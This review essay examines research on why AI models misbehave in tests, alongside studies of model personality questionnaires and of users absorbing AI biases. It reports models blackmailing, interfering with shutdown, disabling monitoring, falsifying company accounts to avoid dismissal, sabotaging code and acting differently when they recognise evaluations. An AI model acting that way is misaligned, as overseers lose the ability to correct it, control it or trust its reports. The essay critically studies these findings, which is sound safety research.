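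Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and behaved the way an AI would in such a story, a pattern it most likely learned from science fiction. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude, as if it had switched from its trained character to a different one.

To test this idea, researchers trained models on new fiction in which AIs act according to Claude's constitution, which describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The models blackmailed less often after this training, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on a larger collection of documents about the constitution, combined with stories of well-behaved AI, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

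This is good evidence that text about AI characters can change how a model behaves under threat, but weaker evidence about where the blackmail came from. The researchers added good stories without removing the bad ones, and good examples might reduce blackmail whatever its cause. Because a model's knowledge of characters draws heavily on human psychology, many of the stories also described the AI's inner life and gave it what the researchers call good "mental health", including healthy boundaries and less self-criticism. An improvement from such stories therefore also fits the human-motives explanation.

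Training a model on explanations of why an action was right reduced harmful behaviour more than training it on examples of the action alone. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios that resembled the tests, in which the assistant always behaved well, but this only reduced the average rate of harmful behaviour across three tests from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's responses also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Conversations in which the assistant advised a user about the user's own ethical dilemma worked at least as well, with far less text.

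Later models score much better on the original test. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the whole set of tests. But Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios like the test, and it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in very different situations. A low score can therefore mean a model has learned how to behave in only one kind of scenario.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

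A more direct way to test the fiction explanation is to train a model from scratch on different text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) each, which is small by current standards.

The researchers trained four models. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, along with text about malevolent non-human minds such as HAL 9000, which together made up about 9% of the documents. For the other two, they used the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents about AIs making high-stakes decisions. The AIs behaved badly in one model's artificial documents and well in the other's.

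Each model then answered 4,174 questions in the role of an AI assistant. Every question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them harmful. The harmful action would help with many possible goals, for example by avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. The artificial documents covered situations like those in about two-thirds of the questions.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Harmful choices, covered situations | Harmful choices, other situations |
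|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Because only the pretraining text differed, these results support the idea that models learn how to behave from text about AI. They are weaker evidence about the effect of stories about evil machines in particular, because the filter removed technical and favourable discussion of AI as well as hostile fiction, and the extra text about bad AI had no effect outside the situations it covered. Choosing at random would also give a score of 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text may have had no strong preference, and training on text about good AI may have created one.

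The filtered model still made the harmful choice in 22% to 31% of cases. It may have learned human motives from the remaining training text or guessed on some questions.

Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text made the harmful choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on extra text about good AI. Even the model trained on extra text about bad AI ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has already been exposed to examples of it. If so, removing all text about bad AI from the training data could be counterproductive.

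The experiment has other limits. The researchers trained each model only once, and multiple-choice answers may not predict what an agent does with real tools. Training on text about good AI also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to bad behaviour more broadly.

It is also unclear how long such effects last. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that training of this kind late in pretraining helped under favourable conditions, but that small amounts of conflicting data afterwards could override it. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived reinforcement learning, although the reinforcement learning itself also rewarded good conduct.

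### Survival in simulated worlds

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents run by eight models into a simple simulated world where they had to find energy. Moving or staying still used up energy, and an agent that ran out died. Agents could reproduce, share energy or kill each other for it. The instructions did not tell them to survive.

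In the harshest version, two agents started next to each other with little energy and no way to find more. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. These percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, so each model may have had as few as six trials.

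In another version, agents had to fetch treasure. All but one of the models always complied when the route was safe. When it crossed deadly poison, four of the eight complied only a third of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time, but they got only about half as far as on the safe route, presumably because the poison killed them. Refusing to go may therefore not have reduced the other models' chances of getting the treasure, since agents that died on the way couldn't collect it.

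Masumori and Ikegami conclude that human writing is full of reasoning about survival and that models absorb it in pretraining. This is plausible, but their experiment can't show it because they didn't vary the training text or compare models before and after post-training. All eight models were probably trained on much of the same human writing, yet some killed while others shared, so something other than a shared survival instinct must explain the difference.

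The instructions also specify that an agent without energy will die, and that it can "attack and kill" others to get theirs. Masumori and Ikegami report similar behaviour with milder wording, but anyone reading those rules might assume that the aim was to stay alive. Telling GPT-4o that it was a player in a simulation game reduced its attack rate from 83.3% to 16.7% but did not change Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

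Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, used a more realistic setting. They had four models manage a company's accounts and warned them that repeated losses would lead to their dismissal. The models reported the figures correctly in two profitable years, but sometimes reported false profits in the three loss-making years that followed. By the last year, three models did so in 80% of runs and the fourth in 40%, although each model had only five runs.

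The models may have been trying to avoid dismissal, but an accountant who wants to please the board might also hide a loss. Lu and colleagues compared good years with bad ones. To isolate self-preservation, they would have had to compare bad years with and without the threat of dismissal.

They also gave 20 models 1,000 dilemmas in which an AI could either act ethically and risk shutdown or preserve itself by doing harm. The models had to give two answers, a "superficial thought" for the user and a hidden "inner thought" that would guide their real actions. GPT-5-Chat chose harm in 0.9% of its superficial thoughts and 92.7% of its inner thoughts.

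This doesn't show that GPT-5-Chat secretly wants to survive at any cost. Asking a model for a hidden thought alongside a public one strongly encourages it to write a scheming character, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed way to reveal a model's real thoughts. Llama-3.1-8B chose harm 45.9% of the time in its inner thoughts but only 4.1% of the time when asked for a single answer, so most of its apparent ruthlessness came from the format of the question.

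Lu and colleagues compare the behaviour to Maslow's hierarchy of needs, in which people whose survival is at risk have little motivation left to act ethically. But the strongest influence they found was a reminder about the task. When they told Qwen3-8B that its mission mattered most and that it could no longer help anyone once shut down, its harmful choices rose from 8.2% to 46.4%. They rose only to 14.6% when the model was told how much it benefited society. This fits the instrumental explanation better than Maslow's theory, although the researchers also told the model in the reminder that it would become "an inactive, useless entity", which may have appealed to a human-like fear of death.

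The researchers also found a pattern of internal activity related to self-preservation in three small models. Strengthening it led to more harmful choices and weakening it led to fewer, much as strengthening Claude's "desperate" pattern increased blackmail. These results show that the pattern can affect a model's choices, but they don't show whether the model learned it from people, from fiction or from reasoning about goals.

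### Self-preservation as a by-product of goals

Chin argues that self-preservation in current models is a by-product of pursuing goals and needs no survival instinct. A model with a goal, suitable tools and enough awareness of its situation will sometimes find that staying in operation helps it reach that goal. Chin relies on the blackmail study and on tests by two safety organisations, Palisade Research and Apollo Research.

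Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that continuing would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it wasn't instructed to allow it, and in 7 of 100 when it was. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied. Apollo found that o1, another OpenAI model, tried to disable its monitoring in about 5% of tests when it had a strongly worded goal, and in less than 1% without one.

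The effect of a strong goal supports Chin's argument. So does the finding in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) that some Qwen models scored higher on misaligned motives when they could reason before answering. Reasoning should strengthen an instrumental motive, because the model has to work out that survival is useful.

Other results fit this explanation less well. The models Palisade tested resisted shutdown more when they learned that they would never run again, although the maths problems would be left unfinished either way. The models might also have cared about future tasks, but concern about their own permanent end is an equally simple explanation. Claude Opus 4's resistance to being replaced by a better successor with the same priorities is also hard to explain.

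*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's advice on replacing an AI system depends on which system it is told it is. The model sees the same evidence twice, once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement. A biased model recommends keeping the current system in the first role and replacing it in the second. This bias was strongest when the new system was less than 2% better, which made the decision most debatable. But a model may argue for whichever role it is given, as a lawyer does for a client, so this isn't clear evidence of a wish to survive.

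Chin also infers that developers should change the incentives around a model, such as its assigned goals and tools, rather than try to restrain an inner drive. *Teaching Claude Why* complicates this, because training on stories reduced blackmail even though the tests offered the same incentives as before. In the formula for resisting shutdown, the training may have increased *c*, the weight the model gives to the harm it would cause. The instrumental explanation can show why blackmail is tempting, but we also need something like character to explain why one model gives in and another doesn't.

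### Power as a means and as an end

Far more of this evidence concerns self-preservation than power. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of simulated communities of agents, distinguishes the two by whether the agent is in need. An agent that attacks another to avoid starving is preserving itself, while one that attacks when it already has plenty is seeking power.

Huang and colleagues define power-seeking as gaining unintended power to achieve an assigned goal, which doesn't require a power motive. Their definition would cover Ann if she took over the residents' committee to get the roof fixed, but not Carla, who would want to be in charge even if the roof were already fixed.

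In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) had leading models manage a simulated computer system and measured how often they showed signs of seeking power beyond what the task needed, such as acquiring unnecessary resources, trying to avoid oversight or resisting shutdown. Their corrected estimates of this rate ranged from 0% to about 5%, depending on the model. The test caught every case when the researchers explicitly told models to seek power, so it could detect such behaviour. Models more often met the literal terms of a task while missing its purpose, or resisted changes to their goals, than they sought power.

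The low rates suggest that the dramatic results elsewhere depended heavily on the scenarios. But in *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models scenarios that always included a safe way to deal with the problem, and still found that harmful behaviour was common. A lack of safe alternatives therefore can't explain all harmful behaviour in these tests. However, their scenarios contained facts chosen to tempt the model, and the results depended strongly on the model's persona and on whether the prompt presented the situation as real.

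*Institutional AI* cites a review that found no clear case of full, intentional power-seeking in current systems, and attributes this to the systems' lack of sophistication. That is possible, but we would also expect to find no clear cases if models had no power motive, so their absence can't support the theory.

A better test would offer a model two equally useful jobs, only one of which gives it authority over others. The model would be behaving more like Carla if it repeatedly gave something up to get the authority, in unrelated settings and with no assigned goal that the authority would serve. None of the experiments described here is set up this way. Researchers can also ask models about their motives, but the answers may not match what the models do.

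### Models in late 2026

Developers publish a system card with each major model to report how it performed in safety tests. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It cited greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month, kept the same rating.

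These ratings cover much more than self-preservation. They also depend on how likely safeguards are to prevent harm, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses alongside the models' own tendencies. A model with a troubling motive could still receive a low rating because it had little chance to act on it.

Models still misbehave in other ways despite progress on blackmail. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code, helped with fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers in simulated high-stakes work. Chin takes such failures as a sign that the motive behind blackmail can return in another form. But helping someone commit fraud would not obviously help a model stay in operation, so these cases may have a different cause.

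Newer models are also better at recognising tests. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines the November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's analysis connected the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far less when it said it was in a test, so a good score is less reassuring when a model recognises tests. According to cheema, the card gives little indication of whether this awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

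## Questionnaires and self-descriptions

Researchers who test models for self-preservation infer a motive from what the model does. Psychologists more often ask people to describe themselves. Their questionnaires are text, so anyone can give the same ones to a chatbot. Most studies use the Big Five, which describes personality by openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and become upset). The respondent reads a statement such as "I worry about things" and picks a number from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). Researchers average the numbers for each trait.

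### What a score would have to show

A person can answer a questionnaire by thinking back over how they have behaved. A chatbot usually begins a conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so it may write the number that fits the character it is playing. The score could still be informative if it met two conditions that psychologists also set for people. The answers should stay much the same on another day or when the questions are slightly reworded. They should also predict behaviour, so that a model that describes itself as careful makes fewer careless mistakes than one that doesn't.

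Stable answers prove little by themselves, since a program that answered 3 to every statement would also be stable. Psychologists took decades to establish that people's test scores are linked to their behaviour, and that link doesn't automatically carry over to a model, which may have learned only that a good assistant calls itself careful. Researchers disagree about whether the tests work on models. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites several studies that support them and three that argue against using self-report tests on models. The disagreement also matters for research on users, because some experimenters use a chatbot's trait scores to measure whether people come to resemble it.

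Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff published a comparison of language models and people in *Scientific Reports* in November 2026. According to Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?*, they gave questionnaires and open questions in German to 70 people and seven models, including ChatGPT-4o, Llama-3 and Gemini 2.5. Each model answered ten times and described itself fairly consistently. The models described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did.

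Ten other people then read the written self-descriptions and judged the writers' personalities. They rated the models higher than the people on every trait, especially emotional stability, so the models came across favourably in writing as well as on rating scales. But 83% of the time the judges could tell whether a person or a model had written a text, which may have influenced their ratings. The 70 texts by models also came from only seven programs.

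### Answers that make a good impression

People taking a personality test tend to shade their answers towards what others approve of. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), Salecha, Ireland and colleagues tested models for this bias by varying how many of a questionnaire's 100 statements appeared at once. A personality test is easy to recognise from 20 statements but not from one. GPT-4's neuroticism score fell from 2.87 when it was given one statement at a time to 2.02 when it was given 20, while its scores on the other four traits rose by between 0.73 and 0.96 points. The average shift was 1.2 human standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to above 88% of it.

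Every model in the study shifted in the same direction. With ten statements at a time instead of one, the shift ranged from 0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2 to 1.06 for GPT-4, and newer, larger models generally shifted more. Paraphrasing the statements made little difference, so memory of the exact wording can't explain the shift. Negating every statement reduced GPT-4's shift to 0.54, which suggests that a tendency to agree with any statement may account for some of it.

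GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey from only five statements more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking one shifted its answers to single statements about as much as showing it five statements together. This suggests that when a model answers 20 statements at once, its answers shift at least partly because it recognizes the survey, and not only because it keeps them consistent with one another.

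The models' answers also passed the usual statistical checks for consistency, even though they depended heavily on the layout. The answers to single statements may not be the true ones either. GPT-4's trait scores in that format were all between 2.87 and 3.64 on the five-point scale, close to what a respondent with no particular personality would get. This bias would produce the Mainz profile, although people flatter themselves too.

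Newer models can still do this on request. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families play 50 invented people with known personalities. Each model filled in the questionnaire twice for each person, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. The instruction to make a good impression moved scores on all five traits in the desirable direction in all nine models, by roughly as much as it does in people.

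The researchers also tried a format that makes flattery harder. The model saw two statements about different traits, such as being organised and being kind, and indicated which was more accurate. The statements in each pair were about equally desirable. Suppose that their honest appeal to the respondent is u₁ and u₂, and that the wish to impress adds the same amount b to both. The answer then depends on

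(u₁ + b) − (u₂ + b) = u₁ − u₂

and b cancels out. With single statements, all 45 combinations of model and trait had shown a statistically clear shift, but with pairs only four did. The scores then matched the invented personalities somewhat less well, perhaps partly because 30 pairs yield half as many answers as 60 statements.

Okada and colleagues did not test whether these models describe themselves too favorably without being told to. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers treated chatbots as patients.

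### Chatbots as therapy clients

Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Takes the Couch*, told ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini that they were psychotherapy clients. The researchers asked them questions from a list for human clients, on subjects such as early experiences, relationships and work. The prompts included reassurance such as "You can fully trust me as your therapist", but none described training as painful.

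Gemini compared pretraining to waking up in "a room where a billion televisions are on at once". It described its later training on human feedback as an adolescence with strict parents, and called testers' attempts to trick it "gaslighting on an industrial scale". It traced a fear of being wrong to a public mistake about the James Webb telescope. Grok wrote about "hitting those invisible walls". ChatGPT described the strain of being both "the guide and the gate", because it has to help people and refuse them. Claude repeatedly declined the role, said it had no feelings, and turned its concern to the user.

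The researchers then gave the chatbots several clinical questionnaires. When they asked the questions one at a time, ChatGPT in its longest-thinking mode scored in the moderate range for anxiety, reached the maximum on a worry scale and passed the cut-off on a screening test for ADHD. When they sent a whole questionnaire in one message, most versions of ChatGPT scored zero for anxiety, and Grok's scores often fell as well. Both chatbots frequently recognised the complete tests. This resembles what Salecha and colleagues found, here in newer models that had not been told to make a good impression.

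Gemini, by contrast, often continued to report severe symptoms after identifying a test. One scale measures dissociation, a feeling of detachment from oneself or one's surroundings. Clinicians have used an average of 30 out of 100 on this scale as a warning sign. Gemini Pro scored 88 when it received the questions one at a time and 54 when it received them together.

These scores don't fit together as a person's would. Gemini Pro scored near the maximum for worry, yet Gemini, like the other two chatbots, scored comparatively low on neuroticism in the Big Five. People who worry heavily usually score high on neuroticism, because worry is a large part of the trait. If similar questions get different answers on different tests, it is hard to say that any of the tests measures a lasting state of the model.

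Khadangi and colleagues argue that the models have a stable way of describing themselves, built around training, evaluation and limits on what they may do. They call this an "alignment conflict schema" and do not claim that the chatbots suffer. On this reading, a warm therapist changes only the wording of the self-description. The obvious objection is that the therapy supplied the story. The researchers acknowledge that the training text contains therapy blogs and trauma memoirs, and that a model asked about its "early years" can easily describe pretraining as a childhood and evaluators as parents.

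They ran 525 more sessions to test this objection, counting themes such as punishment, shame and fear of replacement. Asking each question in a fresh chat made little difference to the overall count, so the story did not need a long conversation. The themes also appeared in a performance review with no therapist, and telling the models that their earlier account was wrong did not detectably reduce the count. But therapy raised it by about half a standard deviation compared with an ordinary interview about the model's life.

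In 100 of the sessions, the researchers varied the interviewer's manner and finished with the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety test scored from 0 to 21. In people, a score of 10 or more indicates moderate or severe anxiety.

| Interviewer's manner | Average GAD-7 score | Sessions scoring 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and supportive | 13.1 | 80% |
| Cognitive therapist, reframing each answer | 14.0 | 96% |
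| Neutral | 0.04 | 0% |
| Declining to engage with feelings | 0 | 0% |

The chatbots could name the GAD-7 in every session, so recognising a test doesn't by itself produce healthy answers. They may instead give answers that suit the role they are playing, calm ones as an assistant under assessment and troubled ones as a therapy client. That would also explain why Gemini kept reporting symptoms after recognising the questionnaires.

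The sessions support the objection with regard to distress, because the anxiety disappeared when the interviewer was neutral. The subject matter persisted, but a chatbot asked about its past or its work has little to report except training, evaluation and limits. The question that drew the most themes, about how the chatbot relates to "the people who evaluate or rely on you", already mentions evaluation. Ordinary knowledge of how chatbots are made could explain most of this persistence without a special schema.

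Khadangi and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with models assigned a different identity. If a model playing a retired postman also described a harsh upbringing and a fear of being replaced, the therapy would be the more likely source of the story.

### Stories about pictures

Psychologists designed picture-story tests partly to see past the way people present themselves. In the Thematic Apperception Test, from the 1930s, a person looks at a picture of an ambiguous scene and tells a story about what led up to it, what the characters think and feel, and how it ends. The theory is that people put their own concerns into the story without noticing.

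In *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests*, Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues (2026) gave seven of the test's pictures to 15 models that can read images. Each model wrote 63 stories. Four models then scored the stories on eight seven-point scales, where a higher score means a more mature view of people and relationships. The researchers chose these four because they agreed best with human experts on 90 stories the experts had already scored.

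The models did best at explaining why people act as they do, portraying complex characters and giving them a coherent identity, with averages between 6.23 and 6.36. They did worst on self-esteem, moral commitment and the handling of aggression, with averages between 4.92 and 5.54. Dzega and colleagues conclude that models "consistently fail to perceive and regulate aggression", but that is too strong because the scores are above the middle of the scale.

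The paper offers two explanations for the lower scores. Post-training may have taught the models to avoid hostile or morally troubling material, especially when a prompt looks like an assessment, or the models may represent conflicts involving such material poorly. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no condition that removed the pressure to avoid the material.

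The scores may reflect writing ability more than personality. Newer and larger models generally scored higher, with GPT-5 averaging 6.7 and an older Llama model 5.1. In people, some of these scales correlate with intelligence. GPT-5 also helped to mark its own stories, as one of the four markers. The scores seem to depend on the procedure as well. When Kundu and Goswami gave 30 pictures to GPT-4o, its stories mostly scored between 3 and 5 on the same scales, but the smaller GPT-4o-mini averaged 5.9 in the later study.

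A more basic problem is that a model's stories may not reveal its character. If a model is like a novelist with a large cast, as the persona account holds, a story about a frightened or violent man may show only that the model can write such a story. Psychologists have also long used picture stories to measure the power motive in people, but neither team scored the models' stories for that motive.

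### Stated motivation and behaviour

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to checking both conditions, stability and a link to behaviour. The team wrote 1,305 tasks, ranging from explaining computer code to counting to a billion, and asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate how motivated they were to do each one from 0 to 100. The models used the whole scale, although one might expect a helpful assistant to claim enthusiasm for everything. Repeated ratings of the same task correlated at 0.88 on average.

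In separate conversations, the researchers offered the models two tasks and told them to choose one and do it. The models tended to choose the task they had rated higher. When a model chose the same task both times, it had rated that task about 12 points higher on average. When it chose differently the second time, there was no clear difference between the ratings. This is better evidence than a questionnaire alone, because the choice came from a different conversation. The evidence is still limited, because the researchers stopped the models before they did any work.

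The ratings also predicted how well the models did the tasks, as scored by another model. Ratings given beforehand had a correlation of 0.33 with performance, which corresponds to about 11% of the variation in performance. Nahum and colleagues note that motivation and performance are linked about as strongly in people.

Some of this link probably comes from the tasks themselves, which included some that no chatbot could do well and some that it would refuse. A low rating may therefore be partly a prediction of failure or refusal. The models' explanations for low ratings included words such as "illegal" as well as "tedious", but a model may invent its reasons afterwards, so these explanations don't reliably show what caused the ratings.

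The researchers held the task constant and added a sentence before it. Telling a model that its effort would make no difference lowered its rating, and it then wrote shorter and worse answers. But that message also said there was "no point in trying hard", so a model that was just following instructions would also have made less effort. Promising $1,000 for success raised the ratings but didn't reliably improve the work. Threatening a loss of money had a stronger effect than the promise in four of the five models, which resembles human loss aversion. If the rating measured something that drives effort, as motivation does in people, raising it should have increased effort more consistently.

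The researchers also asked 162 people how motivated a typical person, or a typical AI system, would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with what people expected of other people and at 0.39 with what they expected of AI. The two sets of expectations were not clearly related to each other, so the models' ratings seem to reflect both. For example, the models gave high motivation ratings for volunteering at an animal shelter, which people expected of a person but not of an AI. A chatbot can't do physical work at a shelter, so this rating more likely reflects what people write about animal shelters than anything the model could do there.

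### Which people the models resemble

The human groups in this research come from only a few countries. Nahum and colleagues recruited theirs in Britain and the United States, and the Mainz participants answered in German. The comparisons on causal reasoning and moral dilemmas used New York students and a sample of Americans. Even a perfect match with any of these groups would not show that a model resembles people in general. The training text is similarly unbalanced, because some societies, especially English-speaking ones, have put far more writing online than others.

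The most direct evidence concerns moral values. Moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into five foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity), and later versions add liberty. In the United States, liberals give most weight to care and fairness, while conservatives weight all the foundations more evenly. Dzega and colleagues cite earlier research in which models gave more weight than people did to the foundations liberals favour, and larger models' answers differed more from human ones. Kundu and Goswami report that the models they tested leaned towards concerns about liberty and oppression, but the researchers collected human answers to only 60 of their 360 questions.

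Training text alone does not easily explain the result for larger models. A larger model learns its text better, so it should more closely resemble the people who wrote it. Either post-training makes the models less like those writers, or the comparison group was unlike them. The writers may differ from the general public in education as well as nationality. In the experiments with short stories, the Assistant picked up habits more readily from helpers linked to universities such as Harvard and MIT.

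Societies also differ in what makes a good impression. Okada and colleagues used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate how desirable each statement was, and they warn that other languages and cultures would need new ratings. A model that gives socially desirable answers may be matching one society's idea of an admirable person, and a questionnaire in another country would then record that ideal as the model's personality.

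A fairer test would give the same questions to people in many countries and to models in those countries' languages, then find the country whose average answers are closest to each model's. Including base models would help separate the influence of the training text from that of the raters. The questions should also cover behaviour, because a model could learn how people in Japan or Nigeria describe themselves without making similar choices.

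## Experiments on whether people take on a model's biases

A model's biases matter more if the people who use it pick them up. Researchers worry in particular about a feedback loop in which people make slightly biased judgements, developers train a system on them, and the system reproduces or enlarges the bias. People who see its output then become more biased, and their judgements may help to train the next system. For example, teachers who are a little too generous to long essays might supply the marks for training an essay-marking program. If the program gives long essays even more generous marks than they did, a new teacher who works alongside it may learn to do the same.

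### One turn of the loop

The best-known test of this idea is *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*). Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces in each were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

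The researchers then trained a neural network for recognising images on these 5,000 answers. It classified 65% of new sets as more sad. When they trained it on the correct answers instead, it was 96% accurate and had almost no bias, so the bias came from the people.

The increase from 53% to 65% has a statistical explanation. People's answers were wrong more than a third of the time, and a program predicting inconsistent answers can improve its score by leaning towards the more common one. In the extreme case, where the answers are random except that 53% of them are "more sad", the faces don't help with prediction, and the program does best by predicting "more sad" every time. Glickman and Sharot trained a network on such answers, and it did this. When the answers were correct apart from a 3% bias, the network's bias stayed at 3%. A system trained this way should therefore exaggerate human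 bias most where people are least consistent.

Next, 50 new people judged 150 sets alone and called 49.9% of them "more sad". For another 300 sets, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change theirs. When the network disagreed, they switched about a third of the time. The answers they gave before seeing the network's also drifted, from 51% "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61% in the last, so they had learned the bias and were not just copying answers.

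Glickman and Sharot repeated the procedure with people in place of the network. Fifty people studied the first group's answers and then called 55% of new sets "more sad", which was not clearly higher than 53%. Another 50 worked with those people's answers and showed no clear drift. Glickman and Sharot also misled two further groups of 50 about whether their partner was a person or an AI. The table shows how many percentage points each group's rate of "more sad" answers rose above its starting point.

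| Who produced the partner's answers | Told it was an AI | Told it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| The network | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| People | 2.5 | 0.9 |

The partner's answers clearly affected people's bias. It is less certain that the partner's label did, though people's bias grew faster when they believed their partner was an AI. Human partners may have passed on less bias partly because they were less biased than the network. Learning from the network was also fairly sensible, because it was right slightly more often (66%) than the people whose answers it had learned from (63%).

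The experiment covers only one round of the feedback loop. Nobody trained a second network on the last group's answers, so the "snowball effect" the paper describes is a prediction.

### Dots, managers and a made-up disease

In another of their experiments, 120 people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. A program with fixed rules overstated the share by about 25 points on average. After working with it, people overestimated by 2.7 points, up from 0.6 when they worked alone. In a follow-up, 50 people who worked only with this program, for longer, overestimated by 5 points. A program that was always right made people more accurate. Its effect was about as large as the biased program's, but people thought the accurate program had influenced them more.

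The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the pictures were of white men. They showed 100 people six faces of different races and sexes and asked them to choose the person most likely to be a financial manager. Some participants then looked at the generated pictures, and afterward they chose white men 38% of the time, up from 32%. Those who looked at abstract patterns instead showed no increase.

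None of these systems was a language model. An earlier study, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), didn't use one either. People diagnosed an invented disease with help from a simulated AI that made systematic errors, and they kept making the same errors after the help stopped. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025) also simulated the AI, and found in several samples that stereotyped output strengthened people's own stereotypes about white men and women.

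*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that the loop applies to language models too. It cites hiring experiments in which people paired with a moderately biased system adopted its racial preferences almost exactly. These results support the claim that bias passes from system to user. The paper also claims that the resulting decisions enter the text that trains the next model, which is plausible, but hiring experiments can't test it.

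### Writing assistants with a built-in slant

Most experiments with language models have looked at opinions, which usually have no correct answer, so they test whether people take on a model's slant. That slant is not always a cognitive bias. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

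Mor Naaman of Cornell University, who worked on that study, published a larger one with his team in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes its two experiments, in which more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on subjects such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote. Some wrote with an AI assistant whose suggestions favored one side. If they typed "In my view", it might complete the sentence with an argument that the death penalty is unconstitutional. Participants then gave their own opinion on a scale from 1 to 5, and those with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its side than those without it.

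Few participants noticed the bias. About three-quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted their views, so the effect can't come only from people defending text they had accepted.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how people might take on a model's biases. Writers with an assistant spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more on judging and developing the ideas it offers. Someone who rejects a suggested sentence about the Eighth Amendment has still thought about it, and may not have thought about the victim's family. Naaman now writes down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for help.

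The researchers chose the model's slant, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how much ordinary assistants shift opinions. People also gave their opinions soon after writing, and the half-point shift might have faded by the following week.

### Whether warnings help

Naaman's team tried warnings before and after the writing task. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes him as saying that "nothing helped". An older chatbot experiment had a similar result. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans discussed political topics with a model that was secretly liberal, conservative or neutral. People who recognised the bias were influenced as much as those who didn't, though people who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected.

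Warnings did work in two newer experiments. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk to a model set up to change their minds. GPT-4.1 argued about housing in one experiment, and Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions in the other. Some people first read a short warning that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in their opinions by 48%. Also telling people which side the model would take did not clearly reduce it further.

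The figure of 48% depends on how the results are averaged. The warning reduced the change by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, from an average of about 8 without a warning. Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage for each topic and then combined them. This is reasonable because the topics differed so much, but it makes the warning look more effective than the raw points do.

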